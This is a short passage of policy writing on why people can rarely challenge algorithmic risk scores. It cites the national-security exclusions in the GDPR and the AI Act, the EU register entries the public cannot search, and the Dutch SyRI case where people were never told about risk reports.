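Scores are hardest to contest in national security. The GDPR and the AI Act both exclude it, and the AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for defence or military purposes. Even the police and migration systems that the Act does cover are listed in a part of the EU's register that the public can't search. Outsiders may therefore never test an intelligence agency's watchlist, although some countries have oversight bodies that could in principle do so.

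Many people also never learn that a model scored them. The law behind SyRI didn't require the authorities to tell people about a risk report. US officials didn't tell asylum applicants that software had flagged their applications, and drivers whom local police stop for a dangling air freshener have no reason to suspect that an algorithm was involved. People who don't know about a score can't ask for an explanation of it. An organisation can sometimes sue on behalf of everyone affected, as the groups that challenged SyRI did, but it has to know that the system exists.
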